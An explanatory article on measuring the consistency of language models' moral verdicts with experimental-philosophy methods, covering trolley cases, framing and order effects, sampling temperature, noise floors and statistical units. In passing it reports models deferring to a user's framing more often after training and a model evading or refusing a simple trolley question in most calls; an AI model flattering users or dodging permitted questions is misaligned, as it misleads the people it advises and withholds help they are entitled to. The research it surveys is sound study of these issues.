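# Testing the consistency of AI models' moral judgments with the methods of experimental philosophy

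## Vignette experiments, language models and consistency

Experimental philosophy uses data, mostly from questionnaires, to test claims that philosophers have usually defended by reflection alone. Its most common tool is the vignette, a short written case that respondents judge. Researchers now give vignettes to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to test whether a model's moral judgments stay the same when only morally irrelevant details change.

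People increasingly ask language models for everyday moral guidance, as van Nuenen observes in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), and if a model's verdict depends on phrasing, so does its advice. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that an evaluator's claim about a model's "values" is subject to the same instability when it rests on one forced choice in one wording.

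### Why philosophers began to test intuitions

Many philosophers argue from cases. They describe a scenario, ask what it seems right to say about it, and count that reaction (an "intuition") for or against a theory. Some have held that consulting one's own reaction is enough, perhaps with a quick poll of one's students. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen 2026) describes experimental philosophy as a push for more vigilance at this step. If an argument depends on what people would say about a case, researchers should ask a reasonable sample of people and keep their own expectations from influencing the answers. Experimental moral philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experimental Moral Philosophy* dates to the 1990s, applies this approach to moral intuitions, judgments and behaviour.

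Most experimental philosophy tries to explain why people judge as they do. A smaller, more combative part set out to show that judgments about cases are not reliable enough to support the conclusions philosophers draw from them. Its evidence concerned either differences between groups, such as cultures, or instability, meaning that verdicts on a case changed with how the researcher presented it. Knobe (2021) recalls that the early studies drew enormous attention from philosophers.

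An experiment by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe from 2007, which Sytsma and colleagues recount, gives the flavour. All 41 participants read about a universe in which earlier events fully determine everything that happens. One group then answered a general question: can a person in that universe be fully morally responsible for their actions? Here 86% said no. The other group read about a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, and answered whether he was fully responsible. Only 28% said no. A philosopher who wanted to know what ordinary people think about determinism and responsibility would have reached opposite conclusions from the two questions. (The sample was tiny by current standards.)

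Philosophers call the argument from such findings the restrictionist challenge. Its first premise is that philosophers use verdicts on cases as evidence. Some of those verdicts vary with factors that have no bearing on whether they are true, and nobody can reliably tell which ones by reflection alone. So a philosopher who relies on an untested verdict may be relying on faulty evidence without knowing it.

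The argument requires only that some verdicts be unstable, but how far it weakens trust depends on how common they are, and Knobe is among those who doubt that they are very common. Other critics have replied that questionnaires record hasty reactions rather than considered intuitions, or that trained philosophers judge cases better than the public does. Another reply, specific to moral cases, is that the effects are too small to support the conclusion. This last reply seems the most useful for what follows, because it makes the dispute about measuring how often verdicts change and by how much.

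### One version each, or every version

In a between-subjects design, the researcher randomly assigns each participant to read one version of the case. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' judgments that is too large to be due to chance must come from the difference between the versions.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, used this design with both laypeople and moral philosophers. In one of their vignettes, a man on a pier sees a shark swimming toward five swimmers. He can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Participants rated their agreement with a claim that he should make the noises. For one group, the claim ended by mentioning that the five swimmers would be saved, and for the other, that the fisherman would be killed. Although both groups had already read about both outcomes, the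 ending shifted laypeople's ratings by a statistically significant amount. The philosophers' ratings showed no significant shift in this vignette.

Such a design cannot show how many individuals would change their answers if the wording changed. Suppose 60% of one group approve of an act under one wording, and 40% of another group approve under a second wording. The 20-point gap could arise because a fifth of people are sensitive to the wording and the rest are not. It could also arise if everyone would give opposite answers to the two versions, with 60% switching from approval to disapproval and 40% switching the other way. Even if there were no gap, many people could still be switching in opposite directions that cancel out.

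A within-subjects design removes this uncertainty by giving every participant all the versions. It has been used to study framing effects, which are changes in verdict that come from describing the same facts in different words. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subjects experiments alone cannot settle how far framing undermines moral judgment, and that all earlier work on moral framing effects had relied on them. They ran a within-subjects study of four kinds of framing effect. But in this design, a participant who remembers the first version may realize what is being tested and make the second answer match, or may judge the second case differently because the first is still in mind.

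### Switch, Push and the doctrine of double effect

The most common cases in this literature involve a runaway trolley. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, introduced a tram driver who can only steer from a track with five workmen on it to a track with one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander and compared two cases. In Switch, the bystander can throw a switch that diverts the trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, also called Footbridge, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man. Pushing him off will kill him but stop the trolley, so that, as in Switch, one person dies and five are saved.

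Thomson judged that the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everybody she had asked ruled out the push. Larger samples are less unanimous. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, summarises earlier research and reports that about four-fifths of participants approve of pulling the lever and about half approve of pushing the man. Among philosophers, PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 show 22% in favour of pushing and 56% against, with the rest undecided or unhappy with the question. The weighted figures for Switch are 67% for switching and 21% against. The gap between reactions to such dilemmas appears across cultures. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) gathered 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They found the same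 qualitative pattern in every country, though its strength varied considerably.

The traditional reason for treating the two cases differently is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the usual four conditions: the act must be good or at least indifferent in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be what produces the good effect, and the good must be weighty enough to justify allowing the bad.

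Switch appears to pass. Turning the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty, so the one person's death contributes nothing to the rescue. Push breaks the third condition because the rescue depends on the heavy man's body stopping the trolley.

The doctrine is only one possible explanation, and neither Foot nor Thomson accepted it. Foot preferred a distinction between the duty not to injure and the weaker duty to give aid. Her driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas someone who kills one person to rescue others breaks the stronger duty to meet the weaker. Thomson objected that a bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so Foot's view implies that the bystander should leave the switch alone, which Thomson thought plainly wrong. She also gave a counterexample to the means-and-ends explanation, in which the side track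 loops back toward the five and only the one person's body keeps the trolley from reaching them. The rescue then depends on that person being there, yet she could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. She proposed instead that shoving someone off a bridge violates a right of his even if he comes to no harm, while turning a trolley onto another track violates nobody's rights.

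None of these accounts has won general acceptance, and Thomson herself later concluded that the bystander should not turn the trolley after all. For a test of consistency it is enough that approving Switch and rejecting Push is a position that a person can hold for reasons. So is approving both, as a strict utilitarian would. Trouble arises when the verdict on Push depends on whether Switch came before it, or on whether the question mentions the five who live or the one who dies. (Philosophers do dispute which details are really irrelevant, a matter for a later section.)

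### What a model does when asked for a verdict

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then samples, or randomly draws, one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model's verdict on Push is therefore one draw from a distribution, and a second request with identical wording can produce the opposite verdict.

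A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest token. The model first gives each token a numerical score. If "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates and the score for "Yes" is higher by an amount *d*, then at temperature *T*

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

With *d* equal to 1, the probability of "Yes" is 73% at a temperature of 1, 81% at 0.7, and over 99% at 0.2, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A low temperature can therefore make a model look far more certain than its underlying probabilities imply. It also exaggerates small effects. If a change of wording moves the probability of "Yes" from 51% to 49% at a temperature of 1, hardly anyone would notice, but near zero the same change turns the answer from almost always "Yes" to almost always "No".

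Researchers use different settings. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, ran their evaluations at a temperature of 0.7 with a "top-p" of 0.95, which means that the software sampled only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to cover 95% of the probability. They also let the model write out its reasoning before answering. The sampling then applies to the reasoning too, so an early draw can change the argument and therefore the verdict. The next section covers how many repetitions a researcher needs to separate such noise from a real effect.

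The draw also depends on the rest of the model's context, the text it receives with the question. This includes any standing instructions from the developer and the earlier part of the conversation. If a user asks about Switch and then about Push in the same conversation, the input for the second question includes the first question and its answer. With stateless calls, which include nothing from earlier requests, researchers can have the same model judge each version of a case without any trace of the other, which is never possible with people.

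Sometimes a model refuses to give a verdict, or only lays out considerations on both sides. Researchers often try to prevent this by restricting the form of the answer. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), the prompt contained two numbered situations and an instruction to reply only with the number of the morally worse one. This makes scoring easy, but it forces a choice that the model might not otherwise have made. Leaving refusals out of the count can hide changes in the model's behaviour. For example, a model given 100 requests under each of two wordings might give 50 approvals and 50 disapprovals under the first, and 30 approvals, 30 disapprovals and 40 refusals under the second. Approval among the answers is 50% both times, even though the model refused far more often under the second wording.

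### Consistency, correctness and agreement with people

Consistency here means invariance, or giving the same verdict when only something morally irrelevant has changed. The same verdict can require a different reply. *Do large language models rank moral values?* swapped the order of the two situations, so a consistent model that first answered "1" had to answer "2" after the swap. A model that answered "1" both times had chosen by position rather than by content.

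If two versions of a case differ only in wording, at least one of two opposite verdicts must be mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* notes this about framing effects in people. On yes-or-no questions that have a right answer, a model that reverses itself on 14% of pairs gets one of the two verdicts wrong in each of those pairs, so it can be right at most 93% of the time.

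Consistency does not show that a model's moral judgments are good. A model that approved of every act in every vignette would be perfectly consistent and useless as a moral adviser. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced a less extreme example in October 2026. They trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to write moral arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, using the model's own judgments of argument quality as the reward. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 6.6% of a set of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy on a separate test that asked for the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem somewhat more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%).

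Placing four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without the training, reduced the reversals further, to 2.1%. With those examples, however, the model called 32 of 587 dilemmas irresolvable although they had a consensus answer, compared with 5 without them. Developers can evidently make a model's judgments more stable under reordering without making them better.

A model's consistency is also separate from its agreement with people. A model that approved of both Switch and Push under every wording and in every order would be consistent, but it would disagree with most philosophers about Push. Matching people's judgments closely can even make a model inconsistent, since a model that gave laypeople's average ratings for both endings of the shark vignette would reproduce their framing effect.

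## Running a human experiment on a model

A researcher may want to know whether the two endings of the shark vignette, which shifted laypeople's ratings, also shift a model's verdict. Pasting each ending into a chat window once would provide very little evidence, because the two answers might have differed even if the wording had been identical. To convert the experiment properly, the researcher chooses a case, writes two versions of it, adds a control, specifies the form of the answer, repeats the requests, classifies the replies and compares the results.

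### From questionnaire to prompt

Models have probably encountered famous cases such as the trolley problem many times during training, together with the usual answers. A model that repeats a memorised answer under every wording will look more consistent than it would on an unfamiliar case. This is a form of contamination, which occurs when a test's published materials are in the training data. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends rewording published items and trying several equivalent versions, since large differences between the model's answers suggest that it is retrieving text it has seen. But new wording weakens the comparison with people who read the original. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, accepted the risk of contamination and kept the published text of nineteen out of twenty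 dilemmas.

The researcher next writes a flip pair, which is two versions of one question that differ in a single factor and should yield the same substantive verdict. For the shark vignette, only the end of the claim changes. Keeping everything else fixed can be hard, because a model may infer more from a detail than the researcher intended. Lin gives the example of a product that costs $8 instead of $5, from which a model may infer that competitors' prices have risen too. Similarly, changing the fisherman's name might suggest a different country with different laws. Stating such background facts in both versions reduces the problem.

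A model that approves of everything would pass this test, so researchers add a positive control, a change that ought to alter the verdict. In the shark case, they could reverse the numbers so that the noise saves one person and kills five. If approval does not fall, the model's consistent answers across the two endings are not evidence of a stable moral judgment.

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment in which GPT-4 passed such a control. In one version of a vignette, a doctor deceives a dying woman about her son's death because he is too busy to comfort her. In the other, he does it so that she can spend her last hour in peace. Across three stories like this, GPT-4 called the deception forbidden in every run of the first version and permissible in every run of the second. A positive control also provides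 a scale for judging the size of other effects. If the ending of the shark vignette moves approval by 5 percentage points and reversing the numbers moves it by 80, the framing effect is small compared with the model's response to a morally relevant change.

The next step is to choose a response format, which must be the same for both versions and can itself bias the verdict. Almeida and colleagues instructed their models to return only a number. In the deception experiment, GPT-4 always complied, but Claude 2.1 wrote long answers in 73% of cases and Llama 2 Chat 70b did so in all of them, so the researchers had to exclude both from that comparison. A later section covers Huang's design for separating the effects of response format.

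The researcher then sends each version many times, in stateless calls. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or continuing until the confidence interval narrows to a width set in advance. Repetition is necessary even at temperature zero, because small numerical differences in the computation and unannounced updates by the provider can still change the output. Some software also stores replies and returns the stored copy when the same prompt arrives again, which would make any model look perfectly stable. Alternating the two versions within one session is a sensible precaution, as *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a 29-point shift in one set of Gemini 3.5 Flash's replies after the same prompt was sent again.

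Replies that give no verdict need their own categories. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) sorted replies into yes, no, other and refusal. In March 2026, he asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in "the Trolley Problem", without describing the scenario. It answered yes in 14% of calls and gave no clear answer or refused in 69%. Excluding that 69% would raise the share of yes answers to 45%, which would suggest that the model was almost evenly split between yes and no. When the prompt described the scenario, it answered yes every time. Himmelreich concludes that the form of the prompt had triggered the evasions, and that researchers must analyse such replies instead of excluding them.

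### Asking the same respondent twice

A model can judge both versions of a dilemma in separate stateless calls, with no memory of the other version, so researchers need not choose between a within-subjects and a between-subjects design. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as an advantage of simulation. With enough calls, a researcher can estimate the probability of "yes" under both wordings for the same model and dilemma, which no human study can do for a single person.

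The researcher can also restore the model's memory by giving it a record of its earlier questions and answers, as Almeida and colleagues did when an original study had shown people several cases in turn. They also replicated two studies of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge conduct as more reckless or an accident as more foreseeable after the accident has happened. In people, most of these effects shrink when the same person judges both the lucky and the unlucky outcome. When GPT-4 saw both outcomes in one context, its ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between them, though its ratings of blame and punishment did. For Llama 2 Chat 70b, most of the effects grew. The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because in the single-outcome version the model had first estimated the probability of an accident. Still, it suggests that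 a consistency score from one conversation may be a poor predictor of consistency across stateless calls, and vice versa.

Stateless calls remove only the memory of the conversation. If the model learned from a paper in its training data that the two endings are supposed to make a difference, clearing the context will not remove that knowledge.

### What counts as a participant

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran each of their studies about 1,000 times on GPT-3.5. The runs are closer to one person answering the same question 1,000 times, forgetting each answer, than to 1,000 participants. They show precisely how that model responds to that prompt, but provide no information about other dilemmas and very little about other models.

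Lin distinguishes three units that are the same in a simple survey. The unit of observation is a single reply. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher samples or manipulates independently, and the unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for analysing replies as if they were independent participants. The dilemma is the natural unit for the claim that a model's moral verdicts change with wording, because that claim is meant to apply to dilemmas beyond those tested.

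How much the mistake costs depends on how similar the replies to one prompt are. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the average number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and deference in Gemini models, had 8,830 replies to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt, with a correlation of 0.171. The design effect is then about 5.15, so the 8,830 replies were worth roughly 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. (The study discloses all this itself, and its main effects survived a corrected analysis.)

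Huang's study follows the stricter practice. It made 1.35 million calls to ten models but calculated its confidence intervals by resampling the dilemmas, of which there were at most eighteen in any comparison. More calls make the estimate for each dilemma steadier, but they don't add dilemmas. Even very stable results are imprecise when there are few cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave matching verdicts on nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, but with only ten pairs the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the true rate could be 99% or only slightly above 70%.

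A claim about language models in general needs yet another unit of analysis, the model, and studies usually include far too few models to support one. *GYROval* notes that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. Models are also not independent of one another. When a study covers only a handful of models, Lin advises treating differences between them as descriptions of those models only.

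### The noise floor

The simplest measure of inconsistency is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two versions received different verdicts. But a model can also give different verdicts when it is asked the same question twice, so some flips may not be caused by the difference between the versions. The rate of disagreement between repeated answers to an identical question is called the noise floor.

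Suppose a model answers "yes" to version A with probability *p* = 0.70 and to version B with probability *q* = 0.55. Two independent answers, one from each version, disagree if the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = 0.315 + 0.165 = 0.48

A flip rate of 48% sounds alarming. But two answers to version A already disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.42, and two answers to version B with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 0.495. The average of these is 0.4575, so the change of wording has added only 0.0225. That number is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, and it always will be. The disagreement across versions is

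*p* + *q* − 2*pq*

and the average disagreement within versions is

*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*².

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², which is (*p* − *q*)². Here it is 0.15² = 0.0225.

The raw flip rate therefore mixes the effect of wording with the model's indecision, and it can rank models the wrong way round:

| P(yes), version A | P(yes), version B | Flip rate across versions | Average disagreement on repeats | Excess |
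|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 48.0% | 45.75% | 2.25 points |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 16.7% | 14.4% | 2.25 points |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

The first two models both shift by 15 points, but one has almost three times the flip rate of the other. The third has the highest flip rate and no framing effect.

Taking the majority verdict under each wording removes most of the noise, but it can hide large shifts and exaggerate small ones. The first model's majority is "yes" under both wordings, so its 15-point shift disappears, while a tiny shift across the 50% line would count as a complete reversal, as it does at a low temperature. It is better to report the shift itself, *p* − *q*, with its uncertainty. The excess is also useful across many dilemmas, because shifts in opposite directions cancel when averaged but their squares do not.

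Noise floors differ so much between models that a researcher cannot use one model's floor for another. In van Nuenen's 2026 study, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of scenarios, and DeepSeek on 86.6%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers, and found that rerunning an identical prompt changed the outcome on 0.13% of items for Claude Haiku and on 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measured the floor directly by running its baselines a second time. On a set of triage choices, the two baselines differed by 1.1 points on average, while prompts that tried to influence the choice moved the results by an average of 15.0 points, too large a shift to be sampling noise.

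For a single dilemma with the probabilities above, about 160 calls per version give an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 65% would take nearly 1,400 calls per version. Far fewer calls are enough if the model's answers hardly vary.

With many dilemmas, each needs fewer calls, because some of the noise averages out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the total variance of a test result into variance from the choice of questions and variance from repeated sampling. For the average shift over *J* dilemmas, with *n* calls per version, the standard error is

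√[(τ² + *s*²/*n*) / *J*]

where τ is how much the true shift varies from dilemma to dilemma and *s*² is the sampling variance *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), taken here as the same for every dilemma. Say τ is 20 points and *s*² is 0.4575, as in the example. Fifty dilemmas with 1,000 calls per version then give a standard error of 2.8 points. Five hundred dilemmas with 10 calls per version give 1.3 points, for a tenth of the calls. Beyond a modest number of repetitions, a researcher who can write more dilemmas should do that instead.

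### The first wave, in 2023

Park and colleagues took 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated well-known psychology experiments on thousands of people, and ran them on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. They could not analyse six of the 14 as planned, because the model gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99% of runs. They named this the "correct answer" effect, since the model answered contested questions as if they had one correct answer. In all 1,030 runs, it judged pushing the man off the bridge impermissible, compared with 83% of the people in Many Labs 2. It judged the action in Switch permissible in 36% of runs. Its verdict on Push did not change when they told it to answer as a person of randomly chosen age, race, religion and education.

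The researchers then reversed the order of the answer options. Six of the nine uniform answers stayed the same, including the one on Push, but the other three changed. In the original order, the model placed itself at the conservative end of a political scale in 99.6% of runs. In the reversed order, it placed itself at the liberal end in 99.3%, so in both cases it almost always picked the last option. When asked how much praise a company chairman deserved, it switched from "a lot of praise" in over 99% of runs to "no praise" in 96%. This result is instructive for measuring consistency because these three answers barely varied between runs, yet they depended on the order of the options. Repeating a prompt reveals the noise in a model's answers but cannot reveal this kind of bias.

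Almeida and colleagues ran eight experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b, generally collecting 100 responses per model. The models usually showed the same effects as people, but larger. In a case devised by Knobe, a company chairman starts a profitable programme without caring about its side effect on the environment. When the side effect is harmful, 82% of people say he caused it intentionally, compared with 23% when it is beneficial. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, the figures were 100% and 0%.

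Part of the exaggeration comes from how researchers express the size of an effect. Cohen's *d*, a common measure, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers, so halving the spread doubles *d* even if the averages stay the same. In the hindsight study with one outcome per respondent, the largest effect in people was 0.83, while the significant effects in the models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. The models' answers also varied about half as much as people's. The spread in people's answers reflects differences between people, while the spread in a model's answers comes from random draws from a single model at a temperature the researchers chose, which they had raised to 1.2 for GPT-4 to get more variety. A difference in percentages or scale points is therefore safer than *d* for comparing a model with people.

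GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.96 in the deception experiment but only at 0.58 in one about valid consent. GPT-3.5's political self-description had reversed with the order of the options, but within a year its successor GPT-4, along with Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, called itself moderate in every valid response, whatever the order.

The third study of 2023 set out to measure models on their own terms. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice, with 687 scenarios in which one of two actions was clearly better and 680 in which neither was. They asked about each scenario in six forms, combining three ways of putting the question with two orders of the actions, and cleared the context every time. They then computed three quantities:

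- The action likelihood is the probability that the model chooses a given action. The researchers estimated it from 5 or 10 replies per form, counting differently worded replies as the same choice when they meant the same thing.
- The action entropy measures uncertainty. For two actions it is 0 when the model always makes the same choice and 1 when it is evenly split. A split of 80 to 20 gives about 0.7.
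- The question-form consistency is 1 minus the average divergence between the choices under each form and the choices averaged over all forms. It equals 1 when the form of the question makes no difference.

A model that chooses the first action half the time under every form of the question has an overall likelihood of 0.5, and so does a model that always chooses it under half the forms and never under the rest. The first model has an average entropy of 1 and a consistency of 1, because it is undecided but unaffected by the form. The second has 0 on both measures, because its choice is certain under each form but changes between forms. Together, the two measures separate indecision from sensitivity to wording, much as subtracting the noise floor does.

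Several small OpenAI models, such as text-ada-001, behaved like the second model, giving confident answers that depended on the form of the question or the order of the actions. Most models chose the better action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, but GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's PaLM 2 had definite preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios, and largely the same ones. The results call for some caution because the researchers tested two models that had helped to write the scenarios, GPT-4 for the clear ones and text-davinci-003 for the ambiguous ones. They also recorded a likelihood of 0.5 when a model gave no valid answer to some form of a question, which makes a refusal look like indecision.

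### Later work

Replicating human studies has since become more systematic. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments and put ten newer models through the original procedures and statistical tests. They score whether a model's answers lead to the same conclusion as people's about whether an effect exists, and separately score whether the effect is similar in size, so an exaggerated effect no longer counts as a close match. Agreement with people was limited and uneven. The models' answers tended to gather at two extremes, while people's clustered around one value, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

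Those scores measure resemblance to people. Researchers have begun to test consistency more directly by varying the prompt on purpose and checking what stays the same. Himmelreich gave four OpenAI models two trolley dilemmas, each in four forms, and treated matching answers as evidence of a stable disposition and differing answers as something to explain. Huang had models rate each course of action under 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction, with each rating made in a separate stateless call. The estimates of each model's position from these ratings varied far less between forms than its yes-or-no answers did.

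## The order in which cases are judged

An order effect is a change in a respondent's verdict on a case caused by the cases they judged before it. In the usual test, a researcher randomly assigns half the participants to judge Switch and then Push, and the other half to judge them in the reverse order.

The design allows two comparisons. For each case, the researcher can compare people who met it first with people who met it second. Those who met it first supply the baseline, since nothing came before. The researcher can also count how many people gave both cases the same rating. If order changes that count, it changes whether people see a moral difference between the cases at all. (The order of the answer options within one question is a separate matter, which belongs with response formats.)

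### Philosophers judge the trolley pair

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of this kind to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. An early count put the philosophers at about 280, all with a graduate degree in philosophy. Besides the trolley cases, the pairs included cases of moral luck, in which the same conduct, such as drunk driving, turns out to be harmless or fatal. Others contrasted doing harm with letting it happen, for example snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. The order effects were about the same size in all three groups.

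*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) describes how order affects judgments of the trolley pair. People who saw Push first tended to condemn pushing the man and then to rate flipping the switch as similarly bad. People who saw Switch first tended to approve of flipping the switch, but they did not then approve of pushing the man, and only about half of them rated the two cases alike.

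At the end, participants answered a general question about whether using one person's death as a means to save several people is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing the death as a side effect. Answering "worse" meant endorsing the doctrine of double effect. Among philosophers, 62% did so if they had seen Switch first, compared with 46% if they had seen Push first. The gap grew to 70% against 28% when the researchers also ordered the moral-luck pair to encourage people to see a difference or discourage them from seeing one. Philosophers with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics were no more consistent, at 62% against 29%. Schwitzgebel concluded that some philosophers had let the order influence their verdicts and then chosen a principle to justify those verdicts.

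One reader, Jeremy Pierce, objected that on some views moral philosophers should work this way, reasoning from judgments about cases to the principles behind them. Schwitzgebel replied that if a factor the philosopher would not endorse, such as the order of the cases, strongly influences which principle the philosopher accepts, then that principle had probably not been guiding the judgments.

Some order effects may be reasonable. Someone who has just judged Push may pay more attention to the death in Switch, and may be right to, which could justify rating Switch differently from people who had not yet read Push. This could not justify a difference in the principles people endorsed afterwards, because by then everyone had read every case. The shift in principles, if it is real, is therefore the more damaging result.

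*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports an attempt to replicate both findings and to find conditions that would weaken them. The study recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was a version of Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim in front of the runaway boxcar. Push and Drop are alike under the doctrine of double effect, but Drop involves no physical contact.

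Switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of the scale to just past the midpoint (*d* = 0.62). The share of people who rated Push and Switch alike was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Philosophers showed no detectably smaller effects than the other academics, in a sample large enough to reveal even a small difference. There was only a slight, non-significant trend in their favour in the equal ratings. (Participants also judged a problem about gains and losses, which the next section covers.)

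Half the participants were told to reflect on each case, consider arguments on both sides, and think about how they would respond to variants. They had to wait 15 seconds before seeing the question. They took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds against 49 on the first case. They also rated the two cases alike less often (39% against 54%), so the instructions affected their answers, but the order effect was no smaller in their group.

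Of the philosophers, 77% knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, and 20% claimed expertise, but none of these groups resisted the order effect better than other philosophers did. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. These results don't establish that specialists do worse, because the difference between the groups was not quite significant, there were only 99 specialists, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had made many such comparisons.

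The shift in principles did not replicate: 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push first. However, the questionnaire had changed in several ways, and a third of the philosophers already knew of research on how philosophers respond to trolley problems. Only 66 of those who did not know of it took the version closest to the original, too few to settle the matter. Answers about one principle did vary with the cases shown. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that it was morally better to harm someone face to face than less directly, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. The effect of order on verdicts is well supported, and Horvath and Wiegmann report that later work has confirmed it in philosophers, but the effect of order on principles is doubtful.

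Order may have influenced the philosophical literature too. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Mike Otsuka recalled his conjecture that philosophers may accept turning the trolley in Thomson's looping-track case, where the rescue depends on the one person's body, because they first met that case alongside Switch. When he presented his students with a case like Push and then a looping variant, most of those who voted judged it impermissible to kill the one person in both. But a show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's preliminary look at published papers found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion.

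### Does the influence run only one way?

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that in earlier experiments the order of the cases affected judgments of some acts more than others. In one experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of participants found it acceptable to flip the switch when that case came first, but 78% did when it came after Push. Approval of pushing stayed at 46% to 48% in both orders. Wiegmann and colleagues proposed that an order effect occurs only when people reject one act and then immediately judge another that they would normally accept. They also expected the effect to be stronger if the two cases were similar.

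To test this, they placed three intermediate cases between Push and Switch, so that each case differed only slightly from the next. In every case, the act would kill one person and save three. Fifty participants rated whether the agent should act, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely). Half started with Push and half with Switch. Another 100 students had each rated a single case, which provided a baseline.

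| Case | Judged alone | In sequence, Switch first | In sequence, Push first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

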